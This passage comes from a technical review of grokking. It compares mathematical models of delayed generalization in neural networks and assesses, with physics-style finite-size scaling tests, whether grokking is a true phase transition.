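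Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this equation for deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear step between them. In a network with two layers of weights, a feature passes through one weight in each layer, so its strength is the product $a = w_1w_2$. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other, as in the simulation by Varma and colleagues:

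$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = w_2(s-w_1w_2), \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = w_1(s-w_1w_2),$$

where $s$ is the strength of the feature in the training data. If the two weights start equal, the product obeys $da/dt = 2a(s-a)$, which is the equation above for $s=1$.

The derivation assumes that inputs are uncorrelated and that features do not compete for the same hidden neurons. Saxe and colleagues found that its solution also approximated simulations that started from small random weights, including one of a network with a nonlinear step, though they warn that the nonlinear result probably depends on the task. Learning a feature takes time roughly proportional to $1/s$, so a network that has several features to learn learns the strongest first, and its error can fall in steps.

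This model alone does not produce grokking, because the training error also stays high until the feature grows. A model of grokking needs a faster way to fit the training data, such as the memorizing lookup table that Varma and colleagues simulated. Multiplying two weights also makes the transition only moderately abrupt. Starting the feature a thousand times closer to zero lengthens the plateau by about 3.5 time units, but the rise still takes 2.2. For the rise to take up only 5% of the run, the feature would have to start at about $10^{-37}$. A plateau twenty times longer than the rise therefore needs something more, such as the faster-than-exponential growth in the parity model by Barak's group.

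### From fixed features to learned ones

Kumar and colleagues start with a network that already has many random features and can fit its training data almost without changing them. If the weights $w$ stay close to their starting values $w_0$, the output is approximately

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

The gradients $\nabla f(w_0,x)$ then serve as fixed features, and training only adjusts how much each one counts. Researchers call this lazy training. It makes the network a kernel machine with a fixed similarity function, the neural tangent kernel. Training becomes "rich" when the gradients change, which means the network is learning new features.

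Kumar and colleagues control the laziness by multiplying the network's output by a number $\alpha$. Suppose a network has output $\alpha(w_1w_2-1)$, both weights start at 1, and the target is 1. With $\alpha=100$, each weight only has to grow to 1.005, so the gradients change by half a percent. With $\alpha=0.1$, each weight has to grow to 3.3, and the gradients more than triple.

The main task is to learn $y = \tfrac12(\beta\cdot x)^2$, where $x$ is a list of $D$ random numbers and $\beta$ is a fixed direction unknown to the network. The starting features are biased toward linear functions, so a lazy network needs on the order of $D^2$ examples, while a network that learns $\beta$ needs only on the order of $D$. Between those amounts, the lazy solution can fit the training examples reasonably well but fail on new ones, and the network can still learn better features.

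Kumar and colleagues split the test loss into an error in overall scale, a misalignment between the weights and $\beta$, and linear terms that the target does not contain. In a run with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, the test loss first rose because the network was fitting the training data with linear terms. The weights began to align with $\beta$ around epochs 1,000 to 2,000, and the test loss then fell. Raising $\alpha$ lengthened the delay, and a small enough $\alpha$ removed it.

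The delay also depends on how well the starting features suit the task. The researchers created labels from patterns ranked from easiest to hardest for the starting kernel to learn. The network generalized at once on pattern 1, after a delay on pattern 70, and never on pattern 100.

Grokking does not need shrinking weights here either. A small network trained on 90% of the addition table modulo 23, again without weight decay, grokked while its weight norm rose. Kumar and colleagues argue that large initial weights delay generalization by making training lazy, and that a large $\alpha$ has the same effect. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, they almost eliminated the delay by setting $\alpha$ to 0.15. Raising weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay at $\alpha=0.5$, and raising $\alpha$ to 1.4 brought it back.

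*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the lazy-to-rich account as a theory of a phase transition. The experiments suggest a milder change, because the delay varies continuously with $\alpha$ and no threshold appears. Kumar and colleagues have no formula for when the change should happen. They found that the transformer soon departed from the linear approximation, long before it generalized, and they conclude that a lazy start is sufficient for grokking but not necessary. This fits the measurements by Chou and colleagues, who found that features for unseen inputs began to improve before test accuracy rose.

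### A proof of a sharp switch

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) prove in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that a change from lazy to rich training can be sharp. They multiply the initial weights by a large number $A$ and apply a small weight decay $\lambda$. They assume that the network is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. They also assume that the output starts at zero and depends smoothly on the weights, and that training takes infinitely small steps.

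At first, weight decay shrinks the weights but hardly turns them, so they stay close to $Ae^{-\lambda t}$ times their original pattern. As long as this factor is large, the output is extremely sensitive to the direction of the weights, and a tiny turn is enough to fit the training data. The sensitivity runs out when the factor reaches about 1, at time

$$t \approx \frac{\log A}{\lambda}.$$

The theorem concerns the limit of very large $A$. For any small fraction $c$, at time $(1-c)\log A/\lambda$ the network gives the same classification as the best kernel solution, the one with the largest margin using the starting features. At some time between $\log A/\lambda$ and $(1+c)\log A/\lambda$, it comes close to a candidate for the largest margin that the whole network can achieve with weights of a given size. For regression, the late solution is a candidate for the smallest weights that fit the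 data. In both cases, Lyu and colleagues prove only that the late solution meets the first-order conditions for an optimum, which a poorer solution can also meet.

"Sharp" in this theorem means short compared with the wait. The factor $Ae^{-\lambda t}$ takes $4.6/\lambda$ to fall from 10 to 0.1, whatever the value of $A$. If the network's transition happens roughly during that interval, a larger $A$ lengthens the wait but not the transition. With $A=100$, the wait is also only $4.6/\lambda$, so the proof doesn't guarantee an abrupt jump at ordinary scales. Similarly, in the amplification equation, the wait depends logarithmically on the starting value, but the rise takes the same time.

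The switch does not always improve generalization. Lyu and colleagues trained a simple network on 256 examples, each made up of 100,000 random signs, only three of which determined the label. The network's early solution spread its weight over many signs and failed on new examples. Its later solution favoured a few signs, and test accuracy rose to 100%. When the researchers instead chose labels that suited the early solution, test accuracy reached 100% and much later fell to nearly 50%, which they call "misgrokking".

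In another test, the network had to complete a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. It fitted the known entries after about 10 updates, with an early solution that filled in the unseen entries with zeros. The test loss dropped only after about a million updates. With the experiment's settings, $\log A/\lambda$ predicts the drop at 230,000 updates, which is the right order of magnitude but about four times too early.

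Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, using full-batch gradient descent. The network fitted the training pairs within a million updates while test accuracy stayed near chance. Test accuracy then jumped to 100% between one million and ten million updates. At their settings, weight decay alone would take 5 million updates to shrink the weights by a factor of $e$, which is consistent with when the jump occurred. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this network, because ReLU is not smooth. Larger initial weights or weaker weight decay delayed the jump. Without weight decay, the network still generalized eventually, but test accuracy no longer rose sharply.

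### Drifting along the solutions that fit

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, describe the plateau without assuming large initial weights or a particular kind of network. They add a small weight decay $\lambda$ to a general training loss $F$:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla F(w) - \lambda w.$$

At first, weight decay hardly matters, and the network follows its ordinary path to some point where the training loss is at a minimum. In a large network, such points usually form a continuous surface rather than standing alone. After a time of order $1/\lambda$, the weights have moved noticeably along this surface. Any step off it would raise the training loss, so only the part of the shrinkage that runs along the surface has a lasting effect. In the slow time $s=\lambda t$, the motion is

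$$\frac{dw}{ds} = -P(w)\,w,$$

where $P(w)$ keeps only the directions along the surface. The weight norm falls while the training loss stays practically constant.

The theorem requires the weights to stay bounded without weight decay. This excludes classification with cross-entropy once the network gets every training answer right, because scaling up the logits then always lowers the loss. Nanda and colleagues' network is such a classifier, so the theorem applies to it only by analogy. The theorem also does not cover test loss. Boursier and colleagues argue that solutions with smaller weights often generalize better, and support this with synthetic regression tasks.

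"Slow drift" suggests steady progress, but the same mathematics can produce a long plateau and a fast rise. Suppose a network computes $u_1^2x_1+u_2^2x_2$, and the true rule is $y=x_1$. Its only training example is $x=(1,\,0.5)$ with $y=1$. Writing $a$ for $u_1^2$, the network fits this example whenever $u_2^2 = 2(1-a)$, and its squared weight norm is then $2-a$. Weight decay therefore favours $a=1$, which is the true rule. Applying the drift equation gives

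$$\frac{da}{ds} = \frac{2a(1-a)}{1+a}.$$

This is the amplification equation with growth slowed slightly. If fitting the example leaves $a$ at 0.000001, $a$ reaches one half at $s\approx7.3$ and goes from 10% to 90% in about 3.3 units. At $s=4$, more than halfway through the wait, the squared norm has fallen by only 0.15%. So a nearly constant norm on the plateau, like the one Lin and Wang measured in their parity-matching runs, doesn't rule out a drift driven by weight decay.

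Boursier and colleagues say that, as far as they know, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. Kumar and colleagues' polynomial task seems to be a counterexample. The two results may differ because of how completely the network fits its training data before it generalizes. Gradient descent stops once a regression loss reaches its exact minimum, and only weight decay or noise can then move the weights. Kumar and colleagues describe the early fit in the polynomial task as imperfect, so the remaining training loss can keep changing the features. Levi and colleagues' linear model is another apparent exception, but its delay in accuracy depends on a threshold.

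### Two distinct kinds of neuron

Rubin and colleagues describe a first-order transition between the states that networks settle into, rather than a change over the course of a training run. In the simpler of their two models, a teacher function labels random inputs. It is a linear function plus a small cubic correction, both along one direction. For each neuron in the student network, they track the overlap $\Phi$ between its incoming weights and the teacher's direction. An overlap of 0 means that the neuron does not respond to that direction, and an overlap of 1 or −1 means that it has specialized.

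For an input with $d$ dimensions, the probability of an overlap has the form

$$p(\Phi) \propto e^{-d\,S(\Phi)},$$

so neurons gather where $S$ is lowest. With little data, the only minimum is at $\Phi=0$. Past a critical point, two more appear at about 1 and −1 that are just as low. Because $d$ multiplies $S$, even small differences in $S$ matter in large networks. A value of $S$ that is 0.05 above the minimum makes an overlap about a third as likely when $d=20$, but less likely by a factor of about $10^{22}$ when $d=1{,}000$. Almost no neurons then have overlaps between the minima.

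Rubin and colleagues combine the settings into one number,

$$u = \frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4 dN},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $N$ is the number of neurons, $\sigma^2$ is the strength of the noise and $\sigma_a^2$ sets the scale of the output weights. For one choice of teacher, the critical value is about 30.2. Doubling the training set quadruples $u$, and doubling the width halves it. The two kinds of neuron coexist past the critical value because each neuron that specializes reduces the remaining error, which weakens the pull on the others. The minima therefore stay equally low over a range of settings.

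Even across settings, part of the change is gradual. As the amount of data grows toward the critical point, the neurons' overlaps spread out along the teacher's direction, making the network more sensitive to that direction. The abrupt change is the appearance of a separate group of neurons. Because the calculation leaves out time, it is consistent both with neurons that move steadily during a run and with neurons that stay near zero for a long time and then move quickly.

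Žunkovič and Ilievski obtain a transition in training time, but their model leaves out feature learning. They assume that earlier layers have already separated the two classes, and they train only the final classifier. The singularity comes from testing on infinitely many examples, which take the place of the infinitely large system in physics, so it doesn't require many neurons to change together.

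### Waiting for a random escape

A network could also make no progress during the plateau. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that it sits in a metastable state, which is stable against small disturbances although a better state exists. Training on randomly chosen batches of examples makes each update noisy, and eventually the noise pushes the network over the barrier between the two states.

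They study linear networks with three layers of weights. For a feature with strength $\eta$ in the data and $a$ in the network, the training loss with weight decay $\beta$ is

$$E(a) = \tfrac12(\eta-a)^2 + \tfrac32\beta\,a^{2/3}.$$

The second term creates the barrier because it rises steeply near zero. With $\eta=0.8$ and $\beta=0.32$, learning the feature to a strength of 0.001 lowers the error term by 0.0008 but adds 0.0048 to the penalty. Gradient descent therefore pushes a weak feature back to zero. In a network with two layers of weights, the penalty is $\beta a$, and the barrier disappears.

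Ersoy and Wiesner treat the noise as a temperature proportional to the learning rate $r$ divided by the batch size $B$. The standard formula for thermal escape then gives an average waiting time

$$\tau = \tau_0\, e^{\,kB/r},$$

where $k$ grows with the height of the barrier. They first trained a network under strong weight decay, so that it kept only one of two features, and then lowered the weight decay. It took about 5,500 epochs to learn the second feature. A network that started with neither took more than 10,000 epochs and learned them in two steps. When they varied the learning rate tenfold, over five values with 50 runs each, the logarithm of the waiting time followed the predicted straight line closely, with $R^2=0.991$.

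This is good evidence for the formula's predicted dependence on the learning rate in that network. Ersoy and Wiesner kept the batch size at 64 throughout, so they did not test the predicted dependence on batch size. Their formula also raises a difficulty about the trap itself, because at $\beta=0.32$ it gives a loss of 0.340 for the state with the weaker feature and 0.320 for the state without it. The supposedly better state therefore has the higher loss.

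It is less certain that this trap explains grokking. A network with ordinary random weights learned both features in about 10 epochs because it never entered the trap. Networks that grok also start from random weights, so the explanation works only if fitting the training data traps them. But the linear networks have no memorizing solution, and in the main experiments the training and test errors stay close together.

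Ersoy and Wiesner did produce a large gap between the errors with only 25 training examples, and test error dropped after a plateau of about 1,500 epochs. But they report a batch size of 64 for this experiment too. Unless they drew examples with replacement, every batch contained the whole training set and the updates had no sampling noise. In that case, something other than a noise-driven escape would have ended the plateau.

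They argue from earlier work that the same mechanism probably operates in nonlinear networks, but do not measure escape times in one. Researchers also disagree about whether grokking networks face a barrier. Bi and colleagues list a rival account in which grokking resembles the slow relaxation of a glass rather than a phase transition. According to Ersoy and Wiesner, the researchers who proposed this account looked for an entropy barrier, which arises when very few routes lead to the better state, and found none.

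### Telling the plateaus apart

The models disagree most clearly about what a feature does before test performance improves. Some of their predictions can be compared directly:

| Model of the plateau | Feature strength | Effect of halving the learning rate | Training without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift | Rises by similar amounts | Plateau takes about twice as many updates | Still generalizes |
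| Exponential growth | Multiplies by a similar factor | Plateau takes about twice as many updates | Still generalizes |
| Random escape | Fluctuates with no trend | Plateau lengthens exponentially | Never escapes |

The lazy-to-rich account fits either of the first two rows, depending on how quickly the features begin to change. The slow drift described by Boursier and colleagues also fits either row, as the example with one training point shows. Rubin and colleagues' transition fits none of the rows because it is defined by comparing settled states.

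Plotting the feature's strength on a logarithmic axis would distinguish exponential growth from waiting, which restricted loss often can't do. In Lin and Wang's task with two possible answers, a rule that contributed a margin of 0.0001 would lower restricted loss by only 0.00005. Even if that margin grew a hundredfold, the loss would still be close to chance level. The long flat stretch in their runs is therefore compatible with both accounts. In modular addition, however, restricted and excluded loss changed thousands of epochs before test loss did, which is hard to reconcile with a feature that makes no progress until it escapes.

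A more general test would be to rerun the second half of a plateau many times. Suppose the plateau lasts 8,000 updates on average for a given type of network. We take one network that has been on the plateau for 4,000 updates, make 50 copies, and train each on its own random order of examples. Under either kind of steady growth, the copies should need about 4,000 more updates and finish at similar times. If grokking is instead an escape over a barrier, the chance of escape doesn't depend on the time already spent, so the copies should need another 8,000 updates on average, with a standard deviation of about 8,000.

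Changing the batch size would also help distinguish noise-driven escape from deterministic drift. If escape takes 150 times longer than $\tau_0$, doubling the batch size would make it take 150 times longer again. Deterministic drift would still take about the same number of updates.

Full-batch experiments provide evidence against the escape account. Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set for every update, which removes the noise that Ersoy and Wiesner rely on, and their networks still grokked. Their optimizer, AdamW, can produce sudden large steps, which could explain an escape without that noise. But Lyu and colleagues also observed grokking on modular addition, using plain full-batch gradient descent with a small learning rate. Their network had only two layers of weights, a depth at which the barrier in the linear theory doesn't exist. Rounding errors still add some noise, but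 nobody has shown that they are large enough to drive an escape.

Lin and Wang's brief changes in weight decay are also evidence against a metastable state. A network in such a state should return to it after a small disturbance and lose any trace of the disturbance, but these changes had orderly effects on generalization thousands of epochs later. Unless the network returns extremely slowly, some progress must have carried over from one part of the plateau to the next.

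## Tests for a phase transition in the physicist's sense

In physics, a phase transition is a change that approaches a true break as the system grows, so a steep curve at one size doesn't establish one. Suppose that, at modulus 100, the share of networks that generalize climbs from 10% to 90% as the training fraction rises from 0.38 to 0.42. If the climb still spans 0.04 in training fraction at moduli around 400 and 1,600, the change is a smooth crossover, which stays rounded however large the system gets. If that span shrinks to 0.01 and then to 0.0025, the curve is approaching a true break.

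No finite system has the break itself, so physicists measure systems of several sizes and extrapolate the trend, a method called finite-size scaling. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that grokking experiments usually have no large-size limit built in. Researchers therefore first have to decide what counts as the size.

### Terms from magnets and boiling water

The control parameter is the setting the experimenter changes, such as the temperature of a piece of iron. The order parameter is a number that distinguishes the two states, such as the iron's magnetization.

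Even in physics, a phase transition need not involve an abrupt jump, as *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) points out. In a first-order transition, the order parameter does jump. For example, water's density drops abruptly when it boils, and liquid and steam can coexist at the boiling point. In a continuous transition, the order parameter doesn't jump, but its curve has a sharp corner. For example, the magnetization of heated iron falls gradually and reaches zero at a definite temperature.

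Susceptibility is how strongly the order parameter responds to a small push. Near its critical temperature, iron responds strongly to a weak magnetic field, and its magnetization also fluctuates more. Researchers can therefore estimate the susceptibility from the variance of the order parameter. As the system gets larger, the peak in susceptibility keeps growing at a phase transition but levels off at a crossover.

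The Binder cumulant describes the shape of the fluctuations. If $m$ is the order parameter and angle brackets stand for averages over many measurements, the cumulant is

$$U = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2}.$$

The Binder cumulant is 2/3 if the magnetization $m$ always has the same magnitude, and 0 if $m$ follows a bell curve centered on zero. In larger magnets, it is closer to 2/3 on the magnetized side of the transition and closer to 0 on the other side, so the curves for magnets of different sizes cross near the transition.

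### The modulus as the size of the system

Bi and colleagues applied these tests to modular addition, with the modulus $p$ as the system size and the training fraction $f$ as the control parameter. They argue that a larger modulus enlarges the same problem, whereas a wider or deeper network would be a different kind of model. They used only prime moduli and a single architecture, a two-layer transformer with a width of 128.

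Their order parameter describes the inside of the network. They ran unseen pairs through it, recorded the activity of its last hidden layer and found the directions along which this activity varied most. They then computed

$$m = \log\frac{V_{\text{top 5}}}{V_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $V_{\text{top 5}}$ is the variance along the five strongest directions and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the variance along all the others. This spectral contrast is 0 when the two are equal and 4.6 when the top five directions account for 99% of the variance. It rises as the activity concentrates in a few directions.

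The broad sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions from 0.15 to 0.80, with 50 random starts for each combination, for a total of 6,500 networks. A denser sweep of 3,300 networks covered fractions from 0.36 to 0.46 in steps of 0.01, at six primes from 149 to 397. Two of those primes, 307 and 397, were not in the broad sweep.

As the modulus increased, the rise in $m$ became steeper and moved into a narrower range of fractions. The other results for addition were:

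| Measurement | Broad sweep | Dense sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction where the Binder curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| Preference for a growing over a saturating peak (AIC difference) | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest Binder value, extrapolated to infinite $p$ | 0.00 ± 0.16 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The crossings showed no significant drift with size in either sweep, which is the best evidence for a shared boundary. Its position is only approximate, because the broad sweep had no fractions between 0.35 and 0.40 or between 0.40 and 0.50, and Bi and colleagues had to interpolate. Their summary also excluded crossings outside the main cluster. A rougher estimate from the broad sweep gave 0.411 for addition, 0.465 for subtraction and 0.431 for multiplication. The spread is smaller in the dense sweep partly because that sweep could find crossings only between 0.36 and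 0.46.

### Does the peak keep growing?

To rule out a smooth crossover, Bi and colleagues measured the variance of $m$ over the 50 networks in each condition and found its peak for each modulus $p$. They fitted two curves to the peaks: a power of $p$, which grows without limit, and a multiple of $1-e^{-bp}$, which levels off. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) compares fits by their errors and their number of adjustable constants. Both curves have two constants, so the comparison depends only on the errors.

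If each prime contributes one peak, the AIC differences mean that the saturating curve's squared errors were about 2.4 times as large as the power law's in the broad sweep and 16 times as large in the dense one. The second ratio comes from only six points.

Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one simple alternative. It is also restrictive, because the growth of $1-e^{-bp}$ slows from the start. If a peak's growth first accelerated and then levelled off, this function would fit the accelerating part badly. The largest modulus is less than eight times the smallest, so a later levelling-off could easily lie outside the data.

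Their definition of susceptibility also differs from the usual one. For a magnet, physicists multiply the variance of the magnetization per atom by the number of atoms, but Bi and colleagues multiply the variance of $m$ by the number of networks. That number is always 50, so the growth they report comes entirely from the variance. Since $m$ is a logarithm with practically no upper limit, the networks' values might spread out simply because $m$ covers a wider range in larger problems.

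Some of the variance may also have little to do with generalization. In an idealized rotation network, each key frequency takes up two directions. Three equally strong frequencies use six directions, which gives $m = \log 5 \approx 1.6$, while five use ten directions and give $m = 0$, even though both networks would add perfectly. The choice of five directions is therefore somewhat arbitrary. Bi and colleagues also got consistent crossings with three directions, but the contrast was weaker with ten.

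### First-order or continuous?

The negative Binder cumulant in the dense sweep may indicate a first-order transition. Near such a transition, some networks should end up in one state and some in the other. If one network in five had $m=1$ and the rest had $m=0$, the cumulant would be −0.67.

That agreement is a coincidence, because −0.67 is an extrapolation to infinite modulus, and only the two largest primes had negative minima. A few unusual networks could also make the cumulant negative. If 49 networks had $m=1$ and one had $m=5$, the cumulant would be −1.05.

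Bi and colleagues therefore looked for two separate groups of networks. Near the boundary, they found only distributions with a single peak, even at the two largest primes. They conclude that the order of the transition is unresolved. Their estimates of critical exponents, the numbers that describe how quantities change near a continuous transition, were also inconclusive. One exponent ranged from 0.5 to 3.0, depending on which pair of sizes they used.

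Hysteresis, in which the change happens at a different setting depending on the direction of approach, would be further evidence of a first-order transition. The linear networks of Ersoy and Wiesner show it clearly. In their equations, a feature of strength 0.8 lowers the total loss only when weight decay is below about 0.29, but a network that has already learned the feature can keep it until weight decay reaches about 0.35. Varma and colleagues saw something similar in modular addition, where networks that had already learned the rule needed only about half as much data to keep it as new networks needed to learn it. But a system that changes slowly can also show this pattern if the experimenter doesn't wait long enough.

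### A boundary at the end of training

Bi and colleagues averaged $m$ over the last 40 checkpoints of each run, so their results describe the models at the end of training. These results don't conflict with the gradual growth that Nanda and colleagues measured within a run.

It is less clear whether the boundary separates networks that eventually generalize from those that never do, because every run stopped after at most 40,000 updates. Many of the networks that Varma and colleagues trained on only 12 to 16% of the table generalized, some after millions of epochs. Their networks had a different design, but the comparison suggests that a boundary near 40% may depend on how long training lasts.

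The limit also affects large and small moduli differently. With batches of 512 examples and 40% of the table used for training, 40,000 updates amount to more than 10,000 passes through the training set at modulus 53 but only about 320 at modulus 397. We don't know whether passes or updates matter more, so this difference might sharpen the boundary, blur it or leave it unchanged.

The experiment also does not measure how much the choice of training pairs matters, because all 50 networks in a condition trained on the same pairs. The network's width was fixed, and Bi and colleagues expect that its capacity could become the limiting factor at much larger moduli. The trend up to 397 therefore can't simply be extrapolated to infinity for this network.

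The limit on training time also matters when locating a boundary in weight decay. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, trained 210 small transformers on addition modulo 97 and estimated that they began to generalize at a weight decay of about 0.016. At that weight decay and the learning rate used, weight decay alone would take about 44,000 updates, or 4,400 epochs, to halve a weight. A follow-up sweep lasted 10,000 epochs, a comparable timescale, so longer training might well move the boundary.

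Verma also compared networks with 0.82 million, 19 million and 85 million parameters. At a weight decay of 1, the smallest network generalized reliably, but the largest collapsed into a state where all its attention heads behaved identically. The comparison used only three values of weight decay, which Verma says is too few for a full finite-size analysis. The experiments show that the outcome depends on size, but they do not show that the boundary sharpens as networks grow.

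### Gradient avalanches

Other claims of a phase transition concern changes over training time. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) bases its claim on a procedure modelled on earthquakes. The procedure places a network's weights on a random graph and assigns each weight the current value of its gradient. Weights with gradients in the top 10% by size pass 30% of their value to their neighbours, which may push those neighbours over the threshold too. The size of the resulting avalanche is the total number of times weights pass on value in this way.

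Wang ran this procedure on networks of eight sizes, from 81 to about 2,000 weights, and fitted the size of the largest avalanche with $s_{\max} \propto N^D$, where $N$ is the number of weights. When $D=1$, doubling the number of weights doubles the size of the largest avalanche. Replacing the gradients with random numbers gives a $D$ of about 1, as expected, because a tenth of the weights always start above the threshold. In real training, $D$ rose from 0.90 before the jump in accuracy to 1.20 after it.

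The task was XOR, which has only four possible inputs, and Wang trained and tested on all four. The jump is therefore fast learning without delayed generalization. Wang regards the lack of separate training and test data as an advantage because it removes complications, but it makes the experiment poor evidence about grokking.

The companion study, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026), does use modular addition, training transformers of six widths, with about 6,600 to 115,000 parameters, on 80% of the addition table modulo 59. $D$ fell from 1.12 to 0.92 around the time of generalization. The XOR paper describes this as the identical signature, although $D$ rose on XOR. Wang takes the opposite directions as evidence that $D=1$ is a critical value that attracts both systems. A simpler reading is that the gradients' structure changes during learning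 in ways that differ between tasks.

The measurement is also too imprecise for this interpretation. In the XOR experiments, the redistributed gradients went back into training, so Wang ran controls that took the measurement without changing the training. In the modular addition controls, $D$ differed by up to 0.14 near the transition, which is more than its distance from 1 on either side.

Both studies vary size, but they use all the sizes together to calculate a single value of $D$ at each stage of training. The resulting curve can't show whether the change would be sharper in a larger network. To test that, Wang would need to compute $D$ separately for a group of small networks and a group of large ones, then compare how quickly it changes.

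### Synergy and merged neurons

In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) measured how neurons carry information together. Information is redundant when several neurons each carry it, and synergistic when it is available only from the neurons in combination. For example, if we flip two coins, we have to look at both to learn whether they match.

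Their network had one hidden layer of 250 neurons and learned addition modulo 97 from 40% of the pairs. They grouped the neurons into ten clusters and searched for the most synergistic and most redundant combinations. With weak weight decay, synergy rose early, fell and then rose again before test accuracy improved. With stronger weight decay, it rose once, to a higher peak, and the network generalized sooner.

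This is another sign of internal change before generalization, but Clauw and colleagues tested only one network size, leaving changes in width and depth for later work, and divided training into phases by the shape of the curves. They suggest that an early peak in synergy might predict grokking, but say this needs more models and statistical tests. They use "phase transition" to describe the training curves and did not run the test that would establish one in the physicist's sense.

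*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the training epoch as the temperature, the sum of squared weights as the order parameter and the variance between 30 runs as the susceptibility. Every run used 500 hidden neurons and modulus 97. The variance peaked at epoch 118, and test accuracy rose fastest at epoch 145.

A steady process can produce a peak like this without a phase transition. If every run follows the same falling curve but some are a few epochs ahead of others, their values differ most where the curve is steepest.

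Chen and colleagues also used the renormalization group, a method physicists use to study how a system looks at coarser and coarser scales. They arranged the neurons in a line so that strongly interacting neurons tended to be close together, merged neighbouring pairs and calculated how the interaction strengths changed. The critical exponents from this calculation agreed within 1 to 10% with those they fitted directly to the training curves. But both analyses used the same network size and modulus, so their agreement cannot replace a test across sizes. Merging 500 neurons into 250 blocks in a calculation does not show how a trained network with 250 or 1,000 neurons would behave.

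### Grokking as a slowly relaxing glass

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, reject the idea that grokking is a first-order transition. They compare memorization to cooling a liquid so fast that its molecules have no time to form a crystal. The liquid becomes a glass, which then rearranges very slowly. On this view, a network on the plateau is moving towards a better state without having to cross a barrier.

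To look for a barrier, they estimated how much of the space of possible weights has each combination of training loss and test accuracy. The logarithm of this volume is the entropy. An entropy barrier would appear as a dip at intermediate accuracies, where the network would have few sets of weights to pass through. They found no such dip for addition modulo 67, with a one-layer transformer trained on half of the addition table. At low training loss, most of the volume belonged to weights that generalized better than those reached by ordinary training.

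Zhang and colleagues also trained the network with an optimizer that adds random motion and pushes it away from training losses it has already visited. The network generalized after about 2,000 updates with hardly any delay, even though its weight norm kept growing. This fits the view that ordinary training explores the good solutions too slowly. However, they call the optimizer a proof of concept and report that it is unstable near generalization.

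The missing dip is evidence against a barrier on the plateau, at least for networks like these, but weaker evidence against a first-order transition between settings. Half of the table is well above the boundary that Bi and colleagues found, and a barrier that exists near a first-order boundary can disappear further away. There might also be a barrier along some property of the weights that test accuracy does not capture.

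Zhang and colleagues add that the accuracy of the most common solutions varies continuously with training loss, whereas a first-order transition requires a jump. But they measured this at only one modulus. A finite system smooths out any jump, so neither a continuous curve nor a steep one at a single size can show whether the transition is first-order. They did compare three network widths, but only with the weight norm held fixed, which largely removes grokking.

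Bi and colleagues argue that shared crossings and a growing peak fit a phase transition better than a general slowdown. Because they limited training time, both explanations remain possible. Repeating the dense sweep with limits of 40,000, 400,000 and 4 million updates would help distinguish between them. If the crossing kept moving towards smaller training fractions as the limit increased, the boundary at 0.418 would mostly reflect slow relaxation. If it settled at one fraction and kept getting sharper as the modulus increased, the case for a phase transition between final states would be much stronger.
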